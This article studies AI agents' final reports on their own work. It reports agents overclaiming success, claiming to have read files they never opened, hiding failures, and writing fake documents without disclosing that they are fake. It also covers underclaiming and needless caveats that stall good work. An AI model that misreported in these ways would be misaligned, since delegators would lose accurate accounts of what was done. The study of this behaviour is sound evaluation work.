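# Overclaiming and underclaiming in AI agents' reports of their own work

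## The ways an agent's report can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a shell, a browser or a code editor. A person or another agent, here called the delegator, assigns the task and leaves the agent to work. The agent ends with a final report, a message that tells the delegator what it did and how the task came out. The transcript is the full record of the agent's actions and of what its tools returned. Transcripts are long, and Yang, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that the final report is often the only account a developer reads before accepting the work.

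An agent's final report can overclaim, by claiming work the agent didn't do or success it didn't achieve, or underclaim, by reporting failure when the work is sound. Researchers have studied overclaiming much more. But the two are linked, because training a model to stop claiming false successes may lead it to report false failures or add excessive warnings to good work.

### One bug, seven reports

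Suppose a billing program crashes whenever a customer signs up on 29 February. The delegator asks an agent to fix the bug and run all 240 tests.

| What happened | Wording of the final report | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixed, all 240 tests ran and passed | "Fixed the leap-day crash. All 240 tests pass." | True success report |
| Crash still there, three tests failed | "Fixed the leap-day crash. All 240 tests pass." | Overclaim |
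| Bug fixed, but the agent ran only the 40 date tests | "Fixed the leap-day crash. The date tests pass." | Omission |
| Crash still there, three tests failed | "I could not fix the crash. Three tests still fail." | Honest admission |
| Bug fixed, all tests passed, but the agent then misread an old error log | "My change did not work. The crash is still there." | Underclaim |
| Bug fixed, all tests passed | "Fixed, and all 240 tests pass, but I cannot rule out problems with other calendars or future versions of the language." | Over-caveated success |
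| Bug fixed, all tests passed | "I changed the date code and ran the tests. Please check whether this meets your needs." | Refusal to commit |

In the omission example, every sentence in the report is true, but the delegator, who asked for 240 tests and reads that tests pass, assumes that all 240 do. Over-caveating is the hardest of the seven to define because it depends on the reader. The warning about other calendars is useless to most companies but valuable to one about to launch in Ethiopia. A caveat is excessive when the evidence does not warrant it or when it would not change what the delegator does next. All seven names apply whether or not the agent meant to mislead.

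Real overclaims are usually subtler than the one in the table. Yang and colleagues searched conversations between developers and coding agents for claims that the agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. The rest mostly misread a measurement or a check, attributed work to the wrong file or version, or presented a guess about a cause as settled. The false claims often appeared alongside real work. One agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done", but the delegator's pull request tracked a different branch. Another added calls meant to create missing database tables and said the tables would now exist, but the routine it relied on discarded every SQL statement because each chunk of SQL began with a comment. This sample is of little use for studying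 underclaiming, since users seldom challenge an agent for being too modest.

### Counting the errors

In the simplest case, every attempt either succeeds or fails, and the agent reports either success or failure, with no caveats or omissions. This gives four combinations of outcome and report. The counts below are for 100 invented attempts.

| | Reported as success | Reported as failure | Total |
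|---|---|---|---|
| **Attempt succeeded** | 54 (true success reports) | 6 (underclaims) | 60 |
| **Attempt failed** | 10 (overclaims) | 30 (honest admissions) | 40 |
| **Total** | 64 | 36 | 100 |

Three rates come out of this table, each with its own denominator:

- The **false success rate** is the share of failed attempts that the agent reports as successes: 10 of 40, or 25%.
- The **false failure rate** is the share of successful attempts that the agent reports as failures: 6 of 60, or 10%.
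- **Claim precision** is the share of success claims that are true: 54 of 64, or 84%.

A delegator holding a report of success cares most about claim precision, and it is tempting to read it off the false success rate. That doesn't work. Writing *s* for the share of attempts that succeed, *F* for the false success rate and *G* for the false failure rate,

claim precision = *s*(1 − *G*) / [*s*(1 − *G*) + (1 − *s*)*F*].

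Claim precision can change even when an agent's reporting habits do not. If the same agent gets harder tasks, so that 20 attempts in 100 succeed instead of 60, and its two error rates stay the same, it makes 18 true success claims and 20 false ones. Its claim precision drops from 84% to 47%. A good figure on one rate also does not guarantee a good figure on another. If 60 of 100 attempts succeed and the agent correctly claims success on only one, it has perfect claim precision and a false success rate of zero, but it has failed to report the other 59 successes.

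The four-cell table puts an over-caveated success in the top left cell with every other true success report. It has no cell for a refusal to commit, so Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CodeActionBench*, add a third column for attempts that end without an explicit claim. How a study counts such attempts can change its headline number considerably. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, sorted the closing messages of 1,730 failed customer-service attempts and found 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 messages that fit neither description cleanly. The false success rate is 36% with the ambiguous messages in the denominator and 45% without them. Because Advani sorted messages only from failed attempts, the figures measure overclaiming but can't give a false failure rate.

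Advani also found reports that carry no information. In a second benchmark, where agents operate simulated phone apps, two of the four agent designs wrote "success" whenever they finished, whatever the outcome. Their false failure rate therefore had to be zero, and Advani left them out of the analysis.

### Did the agent do the work, or did the work succeed?

So far, a report has counted as wrong if it disagrees with the outcome of the task. Under this end-state standard, which Advani applied, we look at the database, the repository or the running service afterwards to see whether the goal holds. We can also check the report against the transcript to see whether the agent did what it reports having done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses this second standard, so an agent overclaims if it reports reading a file it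 never opened, even if its conclusions are right.

A sincere mistake can pass the transcript test and fail the end-state test. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a stress test of a benchmark on repairing broken online services. In a modified version of one task, an outside process that the agent could not reach broke the database again about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs the agent reported the fault resolved. Each time, it had tested the database with one write, which succeeded in the fraction of a second before the fault returned, and had not checked again. On the ordinary version of the task, all 17 reports were correct.

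An agent can also do the work correctly and then misreport it. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent created four new to-do files, as it should have, but reported that the number of pending items had risen from 6 to 14. The correct total was 10. A check of the files alone would have missed the error.

A report can be checked against the transcript by a lenient or a strict standard. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, uses the lenient one. It counts a builder's final report as unsupported only when the records contradict it, so a later failure on hidden tests does not count against an honest report about earlier testing. Nine reports failed this standard, all of which claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the record. Yang and colleagues also count claims that go further than the records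 establish. One of their agents tested a rebuilt plugin against a stand-in for the real program, saw it start in 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that it should start normally. The plugin hung on the next try. Saying "resolved" after a single successful database write seems to be the same kind of error under the strict standard, but it passes under the lenient one. Two studies of similar behaviour can therefore report quite different rates of overclaiming without either being mistaken.

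### More caution, or better checking

At the end of each attempt, an agent has stronger or weaker evidence that it succeeded, and it claims success when the evidence passes some threshold. A developer who wants the agent with the 25% false success rate to make fewer false claims can raise this threshold or improve the evidence, for instance by getting the agent to run the program on 29 February and check the result.

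Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, puts a number on each. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas. Let *H* be the share of successful attempts that the agent reports as successes, *FA* the false success rate, and *z* the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*)  and  *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*FA*)].

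The first quantity, sensitivity, measures how well the agent tells good work from bad. The second, the criterion, measures where it sets the threshold for claiming success. A positive value means the agent is reluctant to claim success. The comparison below shows the invented agent from earlier, a more cautious version with the same sensitivity, and a version that checks its work better.

| | Original | More cautious | Better checking |
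|---|---|---|---|
| True success reports | 54 | 37 | 57 |
| Overclaims | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Underclaims | 6 | 23 | 3 |
| Honest admissions | 30 | 38 | 38 |
| False success rate | 25% | 5% | 5% |
| False failure rate | 10% | 38% | 5% |
| Claim precision | 84% | 95% | 97% |
| Sensitivity *d′* | about 1.95 | about 1.95 | 3.29 |
| Criterion *c* | −0.30 | about +0.67 | 0 |

Caution removed eight overclaims and added 17 underclaims. Better checking removed the same eight and halved the underclaims as well. A study that counts only false successes cannot tell the two agents apart, and claim precision barely separates them. Only the false failure rate gives the cautious agent away. (The exact size of the trade depends on an assumption that the evidence is equally spread out for good and bad work. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three small models on factual questions and found unequal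 spreads in all 42 conditions, so the numbers above are only a guide to the shape of the problem.)

Real models differ more in threshold than in discernment. On a test of when to call a tool, Dong and colleagues found two models with nearly equal balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely called the tool and the other called it most of the time. They could also shift the threshold alone, either by adding a direction to a model's internal activations or by training the model to imitate a copy altered in this way. Both methods changed how readily the model acted, with no significant change in sensitivity. Training on correct answers raised sensitivity and also moved the threshold. These results concern deciding whether to act, and deciding whether to claim success may work differently.

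Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) study something closer to reporting in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They had coding agents attempt 100 software tasks, then asked a second agent running on the same model how likely each patch was to be correct. Telling this reviewer to look for bugs lowered its confidence. With GPT-5.2-Codex, confidence fell by 11 percentage points on working patches and 12 on broken ones, so the reviewer just became more doubtful of both. It fell by 5 points on working patches and 18 on broken ones with Gemini 3 Pro, and by 8 and 16 with Claude Opus 4.5. Those two reviewers seem to have become better at telling working patches from broken ones, but with 100 tasks neither difference was statistically significant.

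A test can avoid rewarding blanket caution by including cases where caution is the wrong choice. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs each task an agent should carry out with a nearly identical one it should decline, and gives credit only when the agent gets both right, so an agent that always acts or always declines scores zero. The same design would carry over to final reports, with each pair made up of sound work and a subtly broken version of it.

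### Calibration

Some reports give a probability instead of a verdict. An agent is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the claims it makes at 80% confidence are true. Kaddour and colleagues' GPT-5.2-Codex reviewer was badly calibrated. It gave patches an average 73% chance of being correct, but only 35% of them were. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, which groups claims by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and success rate, weighting each group by its size.

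An agent's confidence estimates can be well calibrated without distinguishing good work from bad. The invented agent succeeds 60 times in 100. If it ended every report with "60% likely to work", it would be perfectly calibrated, but the delegator would learn nothing about which 40 attempts to redo. Cacioli makes the general point that a model can have perfect calibration and zero sensitivity. Poorly calibrated estimates can also distinguish good work from bad. An agent that states 99% after every success and 90% after every failure is far too confident about its failures, yet a delegator who noticed the pattern could sort its work without error.

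AUROC is the usual measure of that sorting ability when reports include a numerical confidence. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. Kaddour and colleagues reduced the GPT-5.2-Codex reviewer's calibration error to 0.01 just by rescaling its stated confidences against known outcomes, far below the 0.30 that bug-hunting achieved. But the rescaling did not change the order of the patches, which was already poor, with an AUROC of 0.58.

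Training can produce the same mixture. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model for stating accurate odds of success at each step of a text-based household game. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the reward. Much of that improvement came from the model learning that it usually fails. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, in a setting where about 6% of steps belonged to a successful attempt. Discrimination also improved somewhat, with AUROC over the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, but mainly because the model got better at recognising which tasks it would fail. It got no better at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task, which is what an agent has to do in a final report.

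## What each error costs the person who delegates

A delegator who reads a final report can accept the work or check it first. Let *k* be the cost of a check and *L* the loss from accepting bad work, and assume for now that a check always finds the fault and prevents the loss. If *p* is the chance that the work is bad, given what the agent reported, accepting costs *pL* on average and checking costs *k*. The delegator should therefore accept when

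*pL* < *k*.

Repair costs drop out of the comparison, because bad work needs repair however the delegator discovers it.

Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model and have used versions of it since the early twentieth century. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* derives the same rule for deciding whether to pay for protection against bad weather, such as ice on a road. For success reports, *p* is one minus the claim precision, so the delegator should accept a claimed success without checking it when claim precision exceeds 1 − *k*/*L*. If the loss from bad work is 20 times the cost of a check, more than 95% of the agent's success claims must be true to meet that threshold.

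### Two agents compared

Suppose checking an attempt takes one unit of effort, and 70 of every 100 attempts are good. Agent A rarely reports its failures, while Agent B reports failure much more readily, sometimes even when the work is good.

| Per 100 tasks | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| False success rate | 80% | 20% |
| False failure rate | 2% | 15% |
| Success reports | 92.6 | 65.5 |
| Overclaims among them | 24 | 6 |
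| Claim precision | 74% | 91% |
| Failure reports | 7.4 | 34.5 |
| Underclaims among them | 1.4 (19%) | 10.5 (30%) |

Suppose accepting bad work costs the delegator 5. When Agent A claims success, the work has a 26% chance of being bad, so accepting it unchecked costs 1.30 on average, which is more than a check. The delegator should check A's failure reports too, so every task gets checked. When Agent B claims success, the chance of bad work is 9%, so accepting it unchecked costs 0.46 on average, which is less than a check. Over 100 tasks, the delegator loses 30 to B's six overclaims and spends 34.5 checking B's failure reports, or about 0.65 per task.

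The same calculation at other stakes gives these costs per task:

| Loss from bad work | Identical reports every time | Agent A | Agent B | Perfect reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Imperfect reports affect the delegator's decision only when the stakes are in a middle range. If bad work does little harm, the delegator should accept even the attempts that the agent calls failures, and if it does great harm, the delegator should check even the claimed successes. The middle range is *L* between about 1.2 and 3.9 for Agent A, and between about 1.4 and 10.9 for Agent B.

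An agent that hedges everything and one that always claims success both belong in the "identical reports" column. With either agent, the chance of bad work is 30% after every report, so once *L* passes 3.3 the delegator has to check everything.

Richardson also shows that a yes-or-no forecast is most useful when *k*/*L* equals the share of bad outcomes, which in this example means *L* = 3.3. At that value, the report saves a fraction 1 − *F* − *G* of what a perfect report would save, where *F* is the false success rate and *G* is the false failure rate. This fraction is 18% for Agent A and 65% for Agent B. Adding a percentage point to either error rate reduces the savings by the same amount, but at higher stakes the false success rate matters more.

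Richardson found that one set of five-day rain forecasts was useful only to people whose protection cost between 0.2 and 0.6 of the potential loss. Published estimates of that ratio fall below this range for both orchard owners (0.02 to 0.05) and gritting winter roads (0.125). Probability forecasts helped far more users, since each could act at their own threshold. Likewise, an agent that gives a calibrated "92% likely to work" doesn't have to guess how serious a failure would be for the delegator.

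Two of the simplifications matter. First, real checks miss some faults. If a check catches only a share *c* of them, it is worth making when *pcL* exceeds *k*, and some overclaims get past even a delegator who checks everything. Second, delegators may throw away work that the agent calls a failure. If starting again costs *R*, checking the work first is worthwhile only when the chance that it is good, times *R*, exceeds *k*. This requires *R* to be above 3.3 for Agent B and above 5.3 for Agent A. Because Agent A rarely underclaims, the delegator has more reason to discard its "failed" work unchecked than Agent B's, including the occasional piece that was fine.

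### How people respond to hedges

A delegator who follows this rule has to know the agent's error rates, but real readers must infer them from the wording of messages. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied how well they do this, using recordings of a puzzle task. A person who could see a four-piece target pattern described each piece to an AI, which chose one of 24 similar-looking pieces and placed it. The person could not see which piece the AI had placed and had to rely on its message.

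The researchers showed these recordings to 210 people, who took the instructor's role. For each placement, participants rated how likely it was to be correct and how confident the AI sounded. They then chose to accept the placement, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. Five groups saw the same placements and differed only in the information they received about them.

| What participants saw | Accepted correct placements | Accepted wrong placements |
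|---|---|---|
| AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message plus a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, plus hedges that the researchers put on about half of the wrong placements | 74% | 36% |
| Description, plus hedges triggered by the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message plus a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, participants could not tell at all whether the AI was right. A plain description of the chosen piece helped considerably, without making the AI sound less confident.

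Adding hedges helped further. The researchers used the correct answers to decide where to place them. Acceptance of the 36 wrong placements that carried a hedge fell to 34%, compared with 59% in the group that saw only descriptions, while acceptance of correct placements barely changed. A real agent could not hedge this way, because it would have to know which of its answers were wrong.

The more realistic version added a hedge whenever the AI's stated beliefs were spread widely enough across the candidate pieces. It hedged 29 wrong placements and 13 correct ones, so 69% of the hedges were on wrong placements. Acceptance of the 13 correct placements fell from 87% to 49%, while acceptance of the 29 wrong ones fell only from 57% to 41%. Thirteen placements are too few to support a strong conclusion, and none of the differences between this group and the description-only group was statistically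 significant. However, participants were significantly worse at telling right placements from wrong ones than with the researchers' hedges.

The hedges had a precision of 69%, but random hedges would have done nearly as well because about 64% of the placements in the study were wrong. The AI's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing the correct ones among these placements from the wrong ones (AUROC 0.5). The experiment therefore shows the harm from hedges that carry almost no information, and an agent with a better sense of its own errors would presumably do less harm.

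This is evidence about how readers react to unwarranted doubt and to missing doubt. It doesn't measure how often either error occurs in agents' reports. Participants also risked nothing by accepting a placement and lost nothing by asking a question. People might accept hedged work more often when checking it takes an afternoon.

### Alarms that miss and alarms that cry wolf

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in warning systems for decades. If a failure report is an alarm, an underclaim is a false alarm and an overclaim is an alarm that should have sounded but didn't. The researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting on an alarm, from reliance, which is relaxing when there is no alarm. For the person delegating, compliance means taking failure reports seriously and reliance means accepting claimed successes.

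*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) found that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, although one would expect false alarms to reduce compliance and misses to reduce reliance. In the study, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge for faults. Some had no alarm and some had a perfect one. Others had an alarm that gave 32 false alerts in 80 trials but missed no faults, or one that missed 32 faults but gave no false alerts. The researchers told participants which kind of error to expect.

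After a true alarm, people with the miss-prone system responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect one. People with the false-alarm-prone system took 1.69 seconds, longer than the 0.91 seconds taken by people with no alarm. While the alarm was silent, they also tracked the target less well than the perfect-alarm group. They seem to have kept looking at the gauge, even though their system was silent only when nothing was wrong.

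People may benefit less from an agent's accurate success reports if it often underclaims, because they may double-check those reports too. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, found a similar pattern when 60 students searched blurred images for a target digit with an aid that signaled "threat" or "no threat". In two groups, the "no threat" signals were right 90% of the time. Participants used those signals when the "threat" signals were right 95% of the time, but ignored them when the "threat" signals were right only 75% of the time. Making the "no threat" signals less reliable had no such effect on responses to "threat". Participants learned the right answer after every image, so the explanation can't simply be that false alarms are easier to notice.

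Other experiments had different results. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* reports that in a flight simulation with 88 participants, false alarms affected only compliance and misses affected only reliance. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, tried to replicate the greater harm from false alarms in a baggage-screening task and found no general asymmetry. It is therefore an open question whether underclaims would damage trust in success reports.

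Even the cry-wolf effect does not always appear outside the laboratory. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined 497 alerts warning controllers that aircraft might come too close. Although 47% of the alerts were false, controllers at centres with more false alerts did not ignore true ones more often or respond to them more slowly. The controllers were watching the aircraft themselves, and many had already acted before the alert sounded. A delegator who reads only the final report has no such independent view of the work.

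Wiczorek and Meyer's *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* reports an experiment closer to the accept-or-check decision. In it, 72 students gained 10 points for a correct answer, lost 10 for a wrong one, and could give up 2 for a second look. Half heard that they were screening for cancer and half that they were sorting tissue types. With an aid prone to false alarms, the cancer group often re-checked both alarms and all-clears, while the tissue group re-checked least of all. The payoffs were identical, so the difference came from the framing. An agent's alarming language might also change how much a delegator checks, whatever the real stakes.

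People also check too little when a system is usually right. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reviews research suggesting that people are more likely to miss a system's errors when the system is highly reliable. An agent that overclaims only occasionally could therefore do more harm per overclaim than Agent A, whose record would make anyone wary.

The format of a warning also affects how well people act on it. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate* (Bolton and Katok, 2018), students played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay a fixed cost to avoid a possible loss. Some saw the probability of a loss, some saw flat advice to pay or take the risk, and some saw both. Flat advice worked better when it confirmed what people should have done by default. Probabilities worked better when people needed to depart from the default, partly because flat advice lost credibility after it turned out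 wrong. Showing both captured most of the benefit of each. An agent's report that applied this finding would give a clear verdict with a probability attached.

### Chains of agents and actions that cannot be undone

When an agent delegates to another agent, it can base more work on a false report. For instance, one of Yang and colleagues' agents reported "Done" after pushing to the wrong branch. A person might spot the missing changes, but a second agent told to release whatever is in the pull request could ship the old code and truthfully report a successful release.

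Errors compound quickly in a chain of agents. Suppose five agents like B work in sequence, each accepting the previous agent's success claim without checking it, and their errors are independent. If all five report success, the chance that every step is sound is 0.91⁵, or 62%. For five agents like A, it is 22%.

Underclaims also accumulate across steps. If all five steps go perfectly, the chance that no B-type agent reports a false failure is 44% (0.85⁵), so more than half of flawless runs would stop at least once for no reason. With A-type agents, 90% of flawless runs would finish uninterrupted. A company that wants its agents to run overnight without supervision may therefore notice underclaims first, because a stalled run is obvious in the morning, while errors in a finished run may go unnoticed.

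Errors in a real chain probably aren't independent. Agents running on the same model may share blind spots, and the overconfident reviewer that Kaddour and colleagues tested was judging patches from its own model. A check by another agent may take little effort, but it may miss the same faults that the first agent missed. The loss from an overclaim also depends on where in the chain it occurs. A false claim at step one can spoil four later steps, so an early check is worth more than a late one that takes the same effort.

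Irreversible actions raise *L* sharply. Suppose an agent reports that a backup is complete, and the delegator then deletes the original files. If losing the files would be as bad as doing 1,000 checks, the delegator should accept the report unchecked only when the chance of a bad backup is below one in 1,000. Neither A nor B is nearly that reliable, so whatever the agent reports, the delegator should test the backup before deleting anything, because a later test can't recover the files.

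Underclaims can do as much harm as overclaims here. A delegator who reads that a payment failed will often send it again. If the first payment went through, the delegator has paid twice, and the second payment may be hard to recover. A false failure report can also lead the delegator to duplicate an order to a supplier or a message to 50,000 customers. In the accept-or-check model, the only harm from an underclaim is the effort of one check, but that holds only if the delegator checks before retrying.

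### Which error is worse

In the model, the delegator loses *L* by accepting an overclaim and *k* from an underclaim. A check can be worth making only if *L* is larger than *k*, so wherever reports are useful, an accepted overclaim causes a larger loss than an underclaim. Overclaims also make the delegator check honest work. At *L* = 5, the delegator has to check all of Agent A's success reports, including the 68.6 true ones, because some are false.

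Overclaims are also harder to discover. When an agent wrongly reports failure, the delegator checks the work and finds that it was fine. When it wrongly reports success, the delegator has little reason to check, so the error may surface months later or not at all. For example, an agent that claims to have reviewed files it never opened can leave defects that nobody looks for. A delegator who checks only reported failures will learn quite accurately how often the agent underclaims, but may have no idea how often it overclaims.

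Still, the comparison between A and B makes caution look better than it is, because B is also more sensitive (*d′* of about 1.9 against 1.2). The two equally sensitive agents from the previous section give a fairer comparison. With the more cautious one, the delegator avoids eight losses per 100 tasks but has to do 25 extra checks, so the caution is worthwhile if one loss is worse than doing about three checks.

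That threshold rises as agents improve. If the same two agents succeeded 95 times in 100 instead of 60, the cautious one would avoid only one overclaim per 100 tasks and report nearly 28 more failures, almost all of them false. Caution would then be worthwhile only if a loss were at least as bad as about 28 checks. This seems to me the best argument against treating overclaims as generally worse than underclaims, because agents that succeed more often have fewer failures to overclaim about and more successes to underclaim.

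People's responses to repeated false alarms strengthen that argument. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) start with Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10 an hour, and a wolf would kill three $200 sheep, the boy should shout whenever he thinks there is at least a 10% chance of a wolf. But most of those shouts could be false alarms, and the villagers would stop coming. Roulston and Smith's model therefore assumes that a smaller share of people heed warnings as false alarms become more common. When protection cost 1% of the loss and users were moderately impatient, the best threshold for issuing a warning rose from 1% to about 30%, and average costs fell by more than half. If a delegator has begun to skim past an agent's caveats, the agent may likewise prevent more losses by giving fewer of them.

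How far this applies depends on whether delegators stop reading, and the air traffic controllers did not. It also matters less for an agent that gets better at checking its own work. The better-checking agent from the previous section avoided the same eight overclaims with only five extra checks by the delegator. At a 95% success rate, it would make fewer overclaims than the original agent and require fewer checks.

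## How often agents claim success they have not earned

People who delegate work to an agent need to know how often its claims are false to judge how much to check. Across staged tests and ordinary coding work, researchers have found rates of overclaiming from below 1% to above 90%. Much of that spread arises because the studies use different denominators.

### Reviews that skip files

The most detailed measurements come from OverclaimBench, a set of tests that Smyth and colleagues released in September 2026. Each test gives an agent a folder of files and asks for a one-page review that includes how the agent scoped it. In the five scenarios, the agent audits the security of a billing service (100 files), reviews cloud infrastructure code (100), decides whether a payments service is ready for release (221), vets mathematical proofs (240) or plans a software team's next round of work (519).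 The tools work, the prompts don't push the agent to lie, and each proprietary model can take in all the files in a scenario at once.

The researchers ran eight proprietary models in their makers' own command-line tools and four open-weight models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Each model did each task 20 times, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code review tasks. This left 1,140 runs.

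A script then checked which files the agent had opened. It leniently counted a file as opened if a single line unique to that file had appeared in any tool's output. For each incomplete run, a judge (Claude Opus 4.8) received the agent's report and a list of the files it had missed. The judge decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, failed to mention it, or explicitly claimed to have read everything. When the judge assessed each run eight times, it gave the same verdict every time for 91% of runs. Most disagreements were about whether a report was an omission or an explicit overclaim.

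Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9% of the total. In 52.8% of those runs they explicitly claimed full coverage, in 27.5% they did not mention the gap, and in 19.6% they admitted it.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Explicit overclaim | Omission | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 58% | 8% | 33% |
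| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 56% | 40% | 4% |

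Grok-4.6 made explicit overclaims far less often than the other models, but its reports disclosed unfinished work only about as often as Claude Fable 5's, so they would have left a delegator no better informed. Smyth and colleagues therefore count explicit overclaims and omissions together as misleading reports. By this measure, 80.4% of incomplete runs produced a misleading report, with rates for individual models between 59% and 96%.

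In the most extreme example given, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported reading them all in full. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, which was true, but it had opened only 136 of them. One Claude Opus 5 run was much more useful to the reader because it reported reading 74 proofs line by line and named a group of 113 unread ones as the main gap.

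Agents touched every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed full coverage in 409. Even if they also claimed full coverage in all 366 complete runs, at most 47% of those claims would be true. The real figure is probably lower, because in 17.8% of the complete runs the agent read less than half of the lines.

Smyth and colleagues warn against applying these rates to agent work in general. They used only five scenarios, which they made large and scattered partly because agents did not reliably overclaim on simpler ones. They developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. But the rates could also be too low, because agents that recognise a test may report more honestly than they would in real use.

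### Did the skipped files matter?

Each scenario contained one to four planted defects, such as a disabled fraud alarm or a backup job that reported success while failing. Runs that explicitly overclaimed missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 42.0% for runs with omissions and 32.4% for runs that touched every file.

Runs that admitted a gap missed the most defects, 76.8%, though the admission at least lets a delegator know that there may be more to find. Honesty is unlikely to be the cause, because admissions were more common in the proof review, where defects were harder to detect. The same mixing of scenarios affects the other three figures, so the difference between 58.2% and 32.4% does not cleanly measure the effect of skipping files. The link between reading and finding defects is much clearer. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when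 they had not.

An agent can open a file without checking it. The researchers gave a model just one of the faulty proofs and asked for the usual sign-off. In some runs, the model restated the broken step in its correct form without noting the change, then certified that it had checked the proof line by line. OverclaimBench would not count this as an overclaim, because the model did open the file.

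### When other agents do the reading

Smyth and colleagues also tested whether agents report more accurately when they share the work. They did another 1,200 runs with three Claude models and three GPT models. In half of these runs the agent had to give part of the task to subagents (other agents that it starts), and in the other half it had to work alone.

| | Working alone | Using subagents |
|---|---|---|
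| Runs that touched every file | 43.0% | 67.5% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of incomplete runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

The researchers stress the third row and conclude that subagents increase coverage without improving honesty. But the fourth row matters more to someone delegating work. Subagents made misleading reports a third less common because far fewer reviews were incomplete.

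Still, 195 reviews remained incomplete, and agents admitted this in only 12 of them. The increase in misleading reports came from the Claude models, since the GPT models' rate was already close to 100%. One possible reason, which the researchers did not test, is that the main agent sees only what its subagents send back and may not know which files they skipped. In that case, some of these reports would be honest mistakes, and the remedy would be better records from the subagents.

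### Tasks that fail or cannot be done

An agent can always finish the work in OverclaimBench, but *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) obstructs all 200 of its tasks. In some, the agent cannot open the file it needs, or the file does not contain the answer. In others, an unreadable file is next to a readable decoy with a similar name. In the rest, the agent has to download a document, but it has no download tool or the document does not exist. The agent can be honest in every case by reporting the problem or disclosing what it used instead.

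When a file would not open, the 11 models failed to report the problem in 62.5% of attempts on average, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. When the document did not exist, they failed to report this in 60.7% of attempts, and in 45% they wrote a fake document without any hint that it was fake. GPT-5 always disclosed that a document did not exist, but when it lacked only the download tool, it did not report the failure in 72.5% of attempts. A model that is honest about one kind of failure may still be misleading about a very similar one.

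The instructions caused some of this. Many of the file-reading tasks required a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which leaves little room to mention a broken tool. When Guo and colleagues removed that requirement for three of the models, the rate of unreported failures fell by 22.5 to 40 percentage points. When they instead told the same models not to guess and to report any problems, the rates fell from 64–83% to 25–50%. They did not check whether this instruction also made the models report problems on tasks they could complete.

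Agents failed some of Advani's customer-service tasks without any sabotage, and claimed success after 36% of those failures. The rate was a little under half in airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system. Advani suggests that this independent check may discourage false claims, but telecom was the only domain with such a check, and it may differ from airline and retail in other ways.

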